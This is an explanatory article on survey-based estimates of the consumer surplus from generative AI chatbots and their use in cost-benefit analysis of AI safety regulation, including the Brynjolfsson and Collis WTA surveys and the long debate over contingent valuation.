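# Survey Estimates of AI's Value to Consumers and Their Use in Cost-Benefit Analysis of AI Safety Rules

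## Consumer surplus and how surveys try to measure it

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that people would pay for a good and what they do pay for it. Economists use it to measure how much users gain from a product. It matters most for free products, because their value doesn't show up in sales figures. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are mostly used for free. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026 for *What is Generative AI Worth?* and found that three quarters had no paid subscription.

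The size of this gain matters to governments because they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. US federal agencies have had to do this for their major rules since 1993, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 12866, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The order remains in effect, but the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that policies such as President Trump's January 2025 order, which requires agencies to repeal ten existing rules for each new one, have substantially altered how it works in practice. British departments must appraise new regulations in a similar way under the government's manual, *The Green Book* (2026).

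AI safety rules are hard to fit into a cost-benefit analysis. If a government requires developers to test a chatbot before release, or to switch off a risky feature, analysts can count the hours of testing and put a price on them. People who would have used the chatbot for free also lose something if it arrives six months late or never, but no bill or receipt shows how much. Economists have tried to estimate this loss by asking users how much money they would want to give the tools up.

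### A worked example

Suppose a student would pay up to $50 for a month of a chatbot, an accountant up to $25 and a retired man up to $5. If the chatbot costs $20 a month, the student subscribes and gains $30, the accountant subscribes and gains $5, and the retired man doesn't subscribe. Their total gain, the consumer surplus, is $35, and the company takes in $40.

If the company gives the chatbot away, all three people use it, and their surplus is $50 + $25 + $5 = $80. The company's revenue from them falls to zero, and so does the contribution of these sales to gross domestic product, which counts goods at their market price. The users are still $45 better off than before. A rule that took the free chatbot away for a month would reduce their surplus by $80, but this loss would not appear in any market transaction.

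Economists often show the same sum as an area on a graph. At a price of $50, one person would use the chatbot, at $25 two would, and at $5 all three would. A line through these points is a demand curve. *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018) defines consumer surplus as the area under the demand curve and above the price. When the price is zero, consumer surplus is the whole area under the curve.

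### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

There are two ways to put a money value on a good. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to get or keep it. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least money a person would take to give up a good they have. In symbols, let U(money, good) stand for how well off someone is, and let M be the money they have now. Then for a person who lacks the chatbot, WTP is the sum that makes

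U(M − WTP, chatbot) = U(M, no chatbot),

and for a person who already has it, WTA is the sum that makes

U(M + WTA, no chatbot) = U(M, chatbot).

Each equation compares a change with the person's starting point, so WTP is the natural measure for someone who stands to gain a good, and WTA for someone who stands to lose one. But either measure can be used for a gain or a loss. *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists four measures: WTP to secure a gain, WTA to forgo a gain, WTA to put up with a loss and WTP to avoid a loss. The last two value the same loss but make different assumptions about what the person has a right to. If users are entitled to the chatbot as it stands, the government should ask how much would compensate them for its loss; otherwise, it should ask how much they would pay to prevent the loss. People usually name a larger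 sum for WTA than for WTP, so the choice can matter a great deal.

Studies of free online services have mostly used willingness to accept (WTA). Corrigan and colleagues, who studied Facebook, reasoned that it would not make sense to ask people what they would pay for something they already had for free. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise chose WTA because their respondents already had access to AI tools.

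WTA can also measure consumer surplus directly for goods that carry a price. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the AI estimates, points out that a person who gives up a paid good also stops paying for it. The student who values the chatbot at $50 and pays $20 should therefore accept $30 to go without it for a month, which is exactly her consumer surplus. This assumes that respondents count the saving. A subscriber who has already paid for the month saves nothing, and neither does a worker whose employer pays.

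### What people do and what they say

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are values inferred from what people do when money or time is at stake, from stated preferences, which are values inferred from answers to survey questions. For example, a park's value to its visitors can be estimated from the money and time they spend to get there, or from a survey that asks the highest entry fee they would accept.

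In its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, the White House budget office told US agencies to prefer revealed preference data to stated preference data if other things are equal, in a passage that the Bureau of Land Management (2013) quotes. It reasoned that people in markets enjoy or suffer the consequences of their decisions, while people answering surveys may have too little incentive to think hard, or may slant their answers. In November 2023 the office published a revised circular, which *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* goes through section by section, but President Trump's order of January 2025 directed the office to reinstate the 2003 version. The office does allow stated preference surveys where practical obstacles rule out methods based on market behaviour, in guidance that the National Academies reprinted in *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water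 Resources Project Planning* (2004).

It is hard to infer the value of free chatbots from people's behavior, because a person who uses one at a price of zero reveals only that it is worth more to them than the trouble of using it. Surveys can also ask about conditions that nobody has yet experienced, which a proposed rule usually creates. Carson and Czajkowski stress this advantage for environmental policy in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*. A contingent valuation survey is a stated preference survey that describes a change and asks what it is worth in money. The idea dates from the 1940s and its first use from 1963, when Robert Davis used surveys to estimate what hunters and tourists would pay for a wilderness area.

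### How to ask the question

The wording of the question affects the answer, and researchers have tried several formats. The most direct is an open-ended question such as "What is the most you would pay?" The OECD illustrates it with a survey about improving the landscape around Stonehenge. The open-ended format gives an exact figure for each respondent without hinting at what a reasonable figure would be. But many people skip the question, answer zero in protest or name enormous sums. Shoppers rarely have to come up with a price themselves, because they usually see one and decide whether to buy.

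An early alternative was the bidding game, in which an interviewer raises or lowers a sum until the respondent's answer changes. Researchers soon found that the starting sum influenced the final one, and have largely abandoned the format.

The standard method today is to ask each person a yes/no question about a single sum of money, which the researcher picks at random for each person. Bishop and Heberlein introduced it in 1979, when they offered to buy and sell goose-hunting permits at randomly assigned prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied it to AI by asking each respondent whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, for one of seven sums between $1 and $500.

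One answer of this type shows only whether a person's value lies above or below the sum, so researchers need answers from the whole sample. The share of people who refuse a sum is the share whose WTA is higher than that sum, and plotting these shares against the sums produces a demand curve. If each of the three users in the earlier example would accept the same amount that they would pay, all of them refuse sums below $5, two thirds refuse sums between $5 and $25, and one third refuse sums between $25 and $50. The area under the curve is 5 × 1 + 20 × 2/3 + 25 × 1/3, or about $26.67. That is the average WTA, and multiplying it by three users gives the same $80 total as before.

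Each person supplies little information in this format, so researchers need large samples, and their results depend on the statistical curve they fit between the sums. OECD reports that yes/no questions about payment produce substantially higher values than open-ended ones, and that some respondents agree to whatever figure they hear, a habit known as yea-saying. In the AI survey, yea-saying would instead lead to an underestimate of AI's value, because a "yes" there means taking the money and giving up the tools.

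A price list gets more information from each respondent. The researcher asks for a yes or no to each of a series of sums, and the point where the answers switch brackets the person's value. If someone would refuse $20 to give up a chatbot but would accept $50, their WTA lies between the two. A similar method, the payment card, shows a range of sums and lets the respondent pick one. The OECD warns that the range shown can influence the choice.

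In the last format, people choose between options that differ in several features, usually including price. A researcher might offer a free chatbot that declines medical questions and a $10 one that answers them, then change the features and prices and ask again. With enough of these choices, the researcher can calculate how much money makes up for the loss of one feature. Marketers often call this conjoint analysis, a term that Carson and Czajkowski think has outlived its usefulness. They count both this format and the single yes/no question as choice experiments, in which people choose between options whose price or features the researcher varies at random. They think the yes/no question could measure anything the more complex format can, given enough separate samples, but the complex format collects far more information per person and so costs much less.

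### Making an honest answer the best answer

All these questions can be purely hypothetical, and in the AI survey nobody had to give up their chatbot. Economists who want real stakes often use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues (2021) describe how it works for a purchase in *Testing willingness to pay elicitation mechanisms in the field*. The participant states the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the stated amount is at least as high as the price drawn, the participant buys the good at that price. Otherwise, they pay nothing and get nothing.

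The procedure also works in reverse for a good that people already have. Suppose the accountant's true WTA for a month without the chatbot is $25. She states the least she would accept, and the researcher then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the amount she stated, she is paid the offer and gives up the chatbot for the month.

1. She exaggerates and says $40. If the offer turns out to be $30, she keeps the chatbot and misses a deal that would have left her $5 better off.
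2. She understates and says $10. If the offer turns out to be $15, she has to give up something worth $25 to her for $15, and is $10 worse off.
3. She says $25. She trades whenever the offer is worth taking and never when it is not.

Her figure decides only whether she trades, and the draw sets how much she receives, so she cannot raise the payment by overstating her figure. Economists call such a procedure incentive-compatible because answering truthfully is in the respondent's interest. The Facebook auctions that Corrigan and colleagues ran followed the same logic. The lowest bidder in a group gave up the service and received the second-lowest bid.

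People do not always see why they should bid their true value. Burchardi and colleagues tested the procedure on 200 villagers in Uganda with a voucher they could exchange at once for a fixed sum of cash, so the right bid was obvious, and 86% bid correctly. They also cite an earlier laboratory experiment by Cason and Plott in which many participants bid less than $2 for a token worth $2. According to *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, a growing number of experiments show that the values people state shift with the range of prices that might be drawn, which should not happen if everyone reports a fixed value.

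### What a regulator does with the figure

A cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's total cost to everyone it affects with the value of the harm it would prevent. The costs include users' lost surplus, developers' expenses and any other losses, and the rule passes if the harm prevented is worth more than their total. If a month's delay costs the three users $80 and the developer $20, the rule must prevent more than $100 of harm. The test is based on the potential Pareto criterion, which requires that those who gain from a rule could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2024) notes that a payment would meet the criterion if it fell between the WTP of those who gain and the WTA of those who bear the costs. Users who lose access to a chatbot under a rule bear some of its costs, which is a second reason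 to ask them about WTA.

Economists disagree about whether the survey figures are good enough to use in this calculation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose latest estimate for the United States is $183 billion a year, regard the surveys as a sound starting point that may understate what AI is worth to its users. The economist Jerry Hausman, a critic of contingent valuation since the 1990s, argues that respondents invent their answers on the spot and that having no number is better than using theirs. One could also accept that users answer sincerely but reject the figure for this purpose, because it measures the compensation they would want for losing every AI tool for a month, not for losing what a safety rule would take away.

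## The case for the surveys: what generative AI is worth to its users

Most estimates of what AI chatbots are worth to their users come from one group of economists that includes Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Felix Eggers of Copenhagen Business School. Before turning to AI, they used surveys and experiments to value Facebook, digital maps and other free services. They argue that what people gain from a free product should be measured by consumer surplus rather than GDP, and that online surveys are now cheap enough to track it from year to year.

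### What GDP leaves out

When people buy more of an ordinary product, GDP and consumer surplus usually rise together. Brynjolfsson (2025) contrasts this with two cases in which they do not. When people use free phone maps more, their surplus rises and GDP stays the same. When a free product replaces a paid one, as Wikipedia replaced the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, surplus rises and GDP falls.

Photography is one of his examples. People took 80 billion photos in 2000, at about 50 cents each, and 1.6 trillion in 2021, when an extra photo cost them nothing. At those prices, sales fell from $40 billion to zero. People who take photos save that $40 billion and take about 1.5 trillion more photos. The saving is a transfer from the companies that used to receive the money, but the extra photos are new value that GDP does not include.

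Free chatbots raise the same problem. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, give the examples of a user who saves an hour drafting a brief and a parent who uses a chatbot to teach a child algebra. Neither of them pays, so national statisticians have no transaction to count.

This helps to explain a puzzle that Collis describes in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are mostly modest. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, for instance, expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.71% over ten years. Both can be true if most of the benefit goes to people who use chatbots for free.

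The group attributes only part of the puzzle to bad measurement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also expect some productivity gains to arrive late, as they did with earlier waves of computing. Collis and Brynjolfsson point out that companies have to buy software, retrain their staff and overhaul their management before they benefit from AI. The economist Brad DeLong, who is not part of the group, puts more weight on the unmeasured benefits. In *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy* (2026), he expects AI to bring enormous investment and a large gain to users but very little growth in measured GDP. His view is a forecast, so it supports the group's reasoning but not its numbers.

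### GDP-B

The group's remedy is GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods to ordinary GDP. The researchers estimate that surplus from people's WTA, a method they developed in experiments that paid some Facebook users to stay off the site for a month. According to Collis, Facebook alone added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth on this measure from 2004 to 2017.

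The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics raises a fair objection in *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). GDP-B includes only the goods researchers have chosen to value. Measured growth rises each time they add a popular new product, but nobody subtracts the loss if people come to value other things less. For example, someone who now asks a chatbot their questions may get less out of search engines.

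The objection weakens GDP-B as a measure of growth, but it matters less for cost-benefit analysis. A regulator wants to know what users would lose if chatbots disappeared but search engines stayed. People who could easily go back to a search engine should ask for less money to give up their chatbot, so their answers already account for the alternatives.

### The 2026 survey step by step

Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed chatbot users in July 2025 and again in March 2026. They recruited both samples through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. The later survey excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI or never used it, but people who had used it only once or twice could take part.

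They collected 2,000 responses and kept 1,908 after cleaning the data. They screened out bots and people who answered exceptionally fast. To catch people who were not reading, they also included a fictitious AI service in a list of real ones, and nobody ticked it. Half of the respondents finished within 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

Respondents first said which AI tools they used and what for, then estimated how much of their work in the past week the tools had supported. Next, they answered the yes/no question about giving up tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month in exchange for a sum of money. The survey software picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

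The order of the questions may have raised the answers, because people who have just listed everything they do with AI might ask for more money to give it up than people who haven't. The wording could have lowered them. The question refers to "all AI tools" in the paper's main text but to "any AI tool" in the appendix questionnaire, which a hurried reader could take to mean any one of them. People who read it that way would have accepted less, since giving up one chatbot is easy if you can keep the others.

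The AI survey was hypothetical, although Collis says researchers can run the method with real stakes and the blogger assumed they had done so for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say when nothing is at stake and what they do when something is, among their concerns.

### From yes and no to dollars

The researchers turn the answers into a demand curve with a statistical model called a logit. If p is the sum on offer, the model gives the probability that a user says yes as

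Pr(yes) = Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function Λ keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The model uses the logarithm of the amount offered because an extra $10 matters more when the offer is $10 than when it is $500. The researchers choose α and β to fit the curve to the answers as closely as possible.

Their published results imply that α is about −1 and β is about 0.41 for March 2026. With these values, the model predicts that 27% of users would give up AI for a month for $1, 56% for $20 and 71% for $100. Doubling the offer raises the odds that a user accepts by about a third.

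The median WTA is the sum that half of users would accept. The probability is one half when α + β ln p = 0, so

median WTA = e^(−α/β),

which gives about $11.50. As in the earlier example with three users, the mean WTA is the area under the curve that shows the share of refusals at each sum:

mean WTA = ∫ [1 − Λ(α + β ln p)] dp, from p = 0 to p = 500.

This comes to $124.50. The researchers stop at $500 because it was their highest offer, and that choice greatly affects the average.

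To get from one user's month to the country's year, they multiply the mean by the number of users and by twelve:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion.

The number of users comes from census figures and the Real-Time Population Survey, which economists have used since 2020 to ask Americans about their work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues added questions about generative AI to the survey in August 2024, as they explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). By late 2025, 56% of adults under 65 used generative AI. The total leaves out users aged 65 and over, so it is somewhat too low.

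By this estimate, a rule that took every AI chatbot away from these users for one month would cost them about $14 billion.

### Four estimates in two years

The group has published four annual totals for the United States.

| Year or survey | Mean WTA per month | Median WTA per month | Users | Annual consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | not given | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
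| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly below March | not given | not given | $183 billion |

The 2024 total was about a third of one percent of US GDP. The blog post compares it with the $119 billion that the film and sound recording industry added to GDP in the same year, but warns that consumer surplus and value added are different things.

On their web page, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe how they split a rise in the total into its causes. Applied to the figures for July 2025 and March 2026, their method gives these results:

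1. Value growth: the 98.78 million users of 2025 each valued AI at $26.50 a month more in 2026, which adds $31.4 billion a year.
2. User growth: 16.55 million new users at the old value of $98 a month add $19.5 billion.
3. Interaction: the new users also valued AI at the extra $26.50, which adds $5.3 billion.

More than half of the increase therefore came from people valuing AI more highly. Between March and July 2026, the average value per user fell slightly, and the total grew only because more people used AI. If the average was no higher than $124.50 in July, a total of $183 billion requires at least 122 million users.

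### How much of the growth is real

The group's documents give inconsistent values for some of these figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the 2025 median as $3.39 in a table and $2.27 in their text. They write that the number of users grew by 21%, but their table implies 17%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports a 2025 surplus of $112 billion instead of $116 billion. Its chart shows 95 million users for 2025, which explains the lower total and gives growth of 21%. The researchers probably revised their user count and left the old percentage in the text.

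A more serious problem concerns the average of $98. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute it to July 2025, but Collis attributes it to a survey at the end of 2024. He lists the share of users who refused each sum in that survey:

| Offer | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

If you join these points with straight lines, the area under them is $98. The share who refuse falls to half at about $3.40. These figures match the mean and median that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for July 2025, so the two documents almost certainly describe the same survey. July 2025 is the more likely date, because the researchers also mention a small survey of 502 people in December 2024, whose median was only $0.52. If so, the $97 billion figure for 2024 combines 2025 valuations with the number of users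 in 2024.

If it is the same survey, its highest offer was $400, compared with $500 in March 2026. The averages count value only up to the highest offer, so the 2026 average includes value between $400 and $500 that the earlier one leaves out. On the 2026 demand curve, that range accounts for about $18 of the $124.50 average. With a $400 limit in both years, the average would have risen from $98 to about $106.

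The number of users in the 2025 total is probably too low as well. The researchers used February 2025's adoption rate of 48%, but the rate in the same population survey was 52% in May and 55% in August. With those rates, the total for July 2025 would be between $126 billion and $133 billion. After both adjustments, consumer surplus grew by between 10% and 17% from July 2025 to March 2026, rather than the almost 50% the researchers report.

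The rise in the median is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the highest offer. In 2025 about half of users would have given up AI for a month for the price of a cup of coffee, and by March 2026 it took more than three times as much. AI probably became more valuable to its typical user, even if its total value grew much more slowly than in the headline figures.

### Who values AI most

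The more often people use AI, the more money they ask for to give it up. In the March 2026 survey, the median WTA was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between them. No other characteristic made as much difference. The adjusted median was $19.40 higher for Asian respondents than for white ones, $9.40 higher for men than for women, $9.10 higher for people who used AI at work, and only $2.90 higher for people with a paid subscription.

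People who used AI for technical help, practical guidance, finding information or self-expression also valued it more. Using it for writing or for making images and video made no clear difference, and neither did having a college degree.

These patterns are some evidence that respondents did not pick yes or no at random. If they had, heavy users would have answered much like light users, and larger sums would not have persuaded more people. But the patterns show only that people who value AI more tend to give higher answers. They do not show whether $124.50 is the right average, since the same groups would still give the highest answers if everyone overstated AI's value to them by half.

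The researchers' summary of one result is misleading. Their introduction and discussion list the number of AI products a person uses among the factors associated with a higher value, and Stanford HAI repeats this, but the number of products has no effect in their full model. The researchers suggest that users may see the tools as close substitutes.

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed credit and debit card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that customers switched between AI companies readily, especially when a company released a major new model. They cared much more about having some AI service than about which one. This also supports the decision to ask about all AI tools at once. If respondents had been asked to value ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude separately, they could have planned to replace each one with another, and the three answers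 would have added up to far less than the value of having any AI at all.

### Comparison with company revenue

The group concludes that users receive most of the value that AI creates. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, Collis and Brynjolfsson compare Americans' $97 billion of surplus in 2024 with roughly $7 billion of US revenue from the AI products of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Collis calculates from similar figures that about 93% of the gains went to consumers. For the March 2026 estimate, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with consumer revenue of $14.2 billion for 2025. That revenue is worldwide, so the American part must be smaller.

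They see this as consistent with the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Egan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI by different reasoning. They expect competition to hold prices down and leave consumers with a large share of the gains, unless one company's models pull well ahead of the others. Their reason is that customers are sensitive to price and increasingly see the services as interchangeable.

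The revenue figures go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 annualized revenue had reached $25 billion at OpenAI and $19 billion at Anthropic. Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers account for about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and 20% of Anthropic's, so the two companies together receive about $19 billion a year from consumers worldwide. This is still only a ninth of the estimated surplus in the United States alone.

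The gap is so wide that consumers would probably still gain more than the companies even if the survey overstated their surplus several times over. But the comparison cannot confirm the surplus figure, because a company can earn little either from a valuable product it gives away or from a product nobody values enough to pay more for.

### What the researchers say could be wrong

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their work as a starting point and give several reasons it may understate what AI is worth to users. In March 2026, 12% of respondents turned down even the highest offer, $500, and the average leaves out any value above that amount. Respondents may also have forgotten about AI that companies build into other products, such as search results and customer service.

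The researchers also suggest that people may lose more than twelve times as much by giving up AI for a year as by giving it up for a month. This seems plausible for someone who can put off a task for a few weeks but not for a year. But people without AI for a year would have time to find other ways of working, so multiplying the monthly value by twelve could also make the total too high.

Other problems are more likely to make the estimate too high. The researchers acknowledge that people who sign up for online surveys may be keener on digital technology than other people. They think this matters less because they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from a separate source. But that source corrects only the number of users, not how heavily the people in the sample use AI, which is the strongest predictor of how much they value it.

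Paid subscriptions suggest that the survey may have sampled too many AI enthusiasts. In the survey, 25.5% of AI users had a paid subscription, which would make 14% of adults subscribers if 56% of adults use AI. Using card data, Egan and colleagues found that only 2.9% of consumers were paying one of the four major AI companies in April 2026. Some of the difference arises because the survey counted subscriptions that employers pay for and the card data did not. The rest may come from the sample.

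Finally, the researchers argue that any remaining bias probably affects every survey alike, so changes over time are more reliable than the level in any one year. This defense is reasonable if they ask the question the same way each time, but the highest offer rose from $400 to $500 between 2025 and 2026, which appears to have broken that condition.

The researchers do not present their estimate as a complete account of AI's effects on society. It leaves out the profits of AI companies and AI's effects on people's expertise, the pace of scientific discovery and "digital addiction". An analyst who uses the figure to judge a safety rule would have to estimate these separately and avoid counting some benefits twice. Almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, and part of the compensation they would want may be for lost earnings. Some of the same money would then appear in both the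 users' lost surplus and a forecast of the output that businesses would lose.

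## The case against: answers invented on the spot

The AI surveys assume that people who use a chatbot place a value on it, even if they have never thought of a figure, and that a well-chosen question can reveal it. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, deny this for most of what contingent valuation surveys ask about. In *Contingent Valuation* (1994), they traced the method's strange results to "an absence of preferences, not a flaw in survey methodology".

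People learn what coffee is worth to them by buying it many times and regretting the bad purchases. They can't learn what the survival of a seabird colony is worth to them this way, because nobody buys it. When an interviewer asks for a figure, respondents have to put one together from whatever comes to mind, such as how strongly they feel about birds or what seems a decent sum to give to charity. The researcher averages these figures and reports the result as the public's value for the colony, although no such value existed before the interview.

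This is a more serious charge than bias. A better questionnaire can reduce the error if people have a true value and exaggerate it, but if they have no value, better questions and larger samples only give a more precise average of made-up answers. Diamond and Hausman therefore thought improvement unlikely, and in "Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?" they concluded that the survey figures were unfit for either damage claims or cost-benefit analysis.

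Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, was harsher still. In 1994 Diamond had thought the method hopeless, while Hausman had only had doubts about it. After almost two more decades and millions of dollars of research, Hausman concluded that Diamond had been right. He named three persistent problems: people overstate what they would pay when nothing is at stake, willingness to accept far exceeds willingness to pay, and answers respond too little to the amount of the good on offer. He expected the last to be the hardest to fix.

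### The Exxon Valdez

The dispute grew out of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. On March 24, 1989, the tanker struck a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The same year, a federal court ruled that the government could claim compensation for lost passive use value, which is what a place is worth to people who may never go there. Only a survey could put a figure on that loss, because someone in Ohio who is glad that the Sound exists doesn't show it in what they buy or where they travel.

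Alaska paid for a contingent valuation study of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) reported the results to the state's attorney general, and *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the method. The team spent 18 months on the questionnaire and tested it in six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the damage, a program that could prevent another such spill, and how the respondent would pay for it. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for the program if it cost their household a particular sum in a one-time tax. When two designs seemed equally good, the team chose the one likely to produce a lower figure. For example, they showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted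 "don't know" as a vote against.

Researchers who surveyed Americans after the Exxon Valdez oil spill estimated that the public would pay about $3 billion to prevent a similar spill, or roughly $30 per household. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) compares this with a $4 million estimate, by Hausman and two colleagues, of the direct loss from canceled recreation in Prince William Sound. More than 99.8% of the $3 billion therefore depended on trusting the survey.

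Alaska shared the survey results with Exxon, and the company settled for about $3 billion. The match is mostly a coincidence, so it does little to vindicate the survey. By Carson's own account, about $2 billion of the settlement paid for Exxon's response to the spill and restoration work, and only $1 billion was for damage to natural resources. Exxon also had to consider legal questions, including whether maritime law limited its liability.

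Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute meanwhile commissioned a series of studies critical of the method and released them at a public meeting in Washington in April 1992, according to a 1993 article in the magazine Choices. Hausman worked for Exxon and edited the resulting book. Carson worked for the government side and still did when he wrote in 2012. One economist, Kevin Boyle, first worked for the government's lawyers, and the two sides released him in exchange for an expert hired by Exxon's lawyers. Because both sides paid researchers, each result deserves a close look. The most famous one came from the team Boyle joined after the exchange.

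### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask 1,205 shoppers at two malls outside Atlanta what they would pay for a rule requiring covers over ponds of waste oil, which kill birds that land in them. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 migratory birds a year, another 20,000 and the last 200,000. The three groups gave essentially the same answer. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

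Economists call this scope insensitivity. Suppose the average household offers $50 in every group. That is 2.5 cents a bird in the first group and a fortieth of a cent in the last, so a court could reach almost any damage figure by choosing which survey's value per bird to multiply. Critics concluded that people were offering a sum they had in mind for good causes of this sort, or buying the pleasant feeling of giving, rather than valuing the birds at all.

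Carson replies that the questionnaire also described the deaths as shares of the bird population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". A respondent who cares whether the population survives has little reason to pay more to prevent the largest loss than the smallest, and he thinks many professional ecologists would have answered the same way. Michael Hanemann, who had worked with him on the Alaska survey, repeated the study in a shopping mall with 1% of the birds at risk in one version and 10% in the other. People offered substantially more in the 10% version.

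This is a good answer to the birds study, but it does not explain a companion experiment that Desvousges and colleagues ran on 1,607 other shoppers. Some valued a program to limit the damage from small oil spills. The rest valued the same program, described in the same words, plus extra measures for large spills. They did not offer more for the larger program, and they offered less when people could name their own sum. Carson's general point that many people doubt the government can deliver a very large project, and so value it less, could apply here. That may be true, but it could excuse almost any failure unless researchers also ask respondents what they believe.

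In the same experiment, 34% of respondents said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000, but only 3% of those asked to name their own figure went that high. If people had settled values, the question format should not make a tenfold difference.

Other surveys have passed scope tests. In a 1997 review, Carson found 30 comparisons in which separate groups gave significantly higher values for a larger good. Two of them came from large surveys with face-to-face interviews, one about pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone in Australia. In both, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good. Whitehead (2013), summarizing a reply to Hausman that he wrote with three other economists, also says that contingent valuation studies tend to pass scope tests. Carson gives no matching count of failures, so his 30 cases show that surveys can pass but not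 how often they do.

He does say where surveys tend to fail. When a program has several results, such as protecting several endangered species, people struggle to value each one separately. They also handle small probabilities badly, as they do when they buy insurance. This second weakness matters for AI safety rules, though not for estimating the loss to consumers. An analyst who surveyed people on what they would pay for a slightly lower chance of an AI disaster would be using the method where even its defenders expect it to do poorly.

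### Adding up

A scope test checks only that people offer more for more. Diamond and Hausman wanted to know whether they offer the right amount more, which takes an adding-up test. Suppose a household would pay $30 to protect a lake and a forest together, and $20 to protect the lake alone. Once it has the lake and has paid the $20, it should be willing to pay exactly $10 more for the forest:

WTP(lake and forest) = WTP(lake) + WTP(forest, once the lake is safe and paid for).

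The last term has to be the value of the forest to someone who already has the lake. A household that knows nothing about the lake might rationally offer $18 for the forest, because each would partly make up for the loss of the other. Diamond and Hausman wrote in 1994 that they knew of no survey that had passed this test.

A related problem is embedding, which Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, define as people offering less for a good after valuing a broader one that includes it. In an extreme case, Kemp and Maxwell (1993) began with a wide range of public goods and narrowed the question step by step. People ended up offering 1/300 as much for the final good as others who were asked only about that good. Baron and Greene's experiments suggest that people respond to how prominent the type of good is in their minds and pay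 less attention to the quantity. Baron and Greene side with the critics on this, but think techniques from decision analysis could improve the answers.

Carson responds that order should matter. Someone who has just agreed to pay for a clean lake has less money left and less need of a clean river, and politicians fight over which project comes up first for the same reason. Theory does predict some effect, but it is harder to believe that this alone explains a 300-fold drop. A household that has promised $100 out of an income of $50,000 is barely poorer, so nearly all of the drop would have to come from people seeing the goods as substitutes.

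His answer on adding-up is stronger. In 1997, Ian Bateman and colleagues ran the test on students using coffee and pizza, which students know well, and the students failed. If people who buy pizza every week fail the test, failing it cannot by itself show that someone has invented a value for a lake. A critic might say that the value of pizza is partly invented too, but the same objection would then apply to market prices, which economists use in cost-benefit analysis every day.

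Desvousges and two other economists published a new adding-up test in 2015, Whitehead criticized it, and in 2020 they pointed out an error in his criticism and accused him of 11 other errors. Whitehead (2024) admits the first error, argues that it changes none of his conclusions, and defends most of the rest as standard practice. Leamer and Lustig (2017) raise a different worry about stated preference data. They try to account for respondents who answer by rule of thumb instead of weighing the options, and find that the estimates vary considerably depending on which rules of thumb they include. Leamer sat on the government panel that cautiously endorsed contingent valuation in 1993, so he is not a natural opponent of the method.

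### Some number or no number

Even if the survey figures are poor, someone has to decide what to use in their place. Carson argues that leaving a value out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to setting it at zero, which is almost never right. Banning an activity whatever the cost treats the thing the ban protects as having unlimited value. A rough survey figure is better than assuming a value of either zero or infinity.

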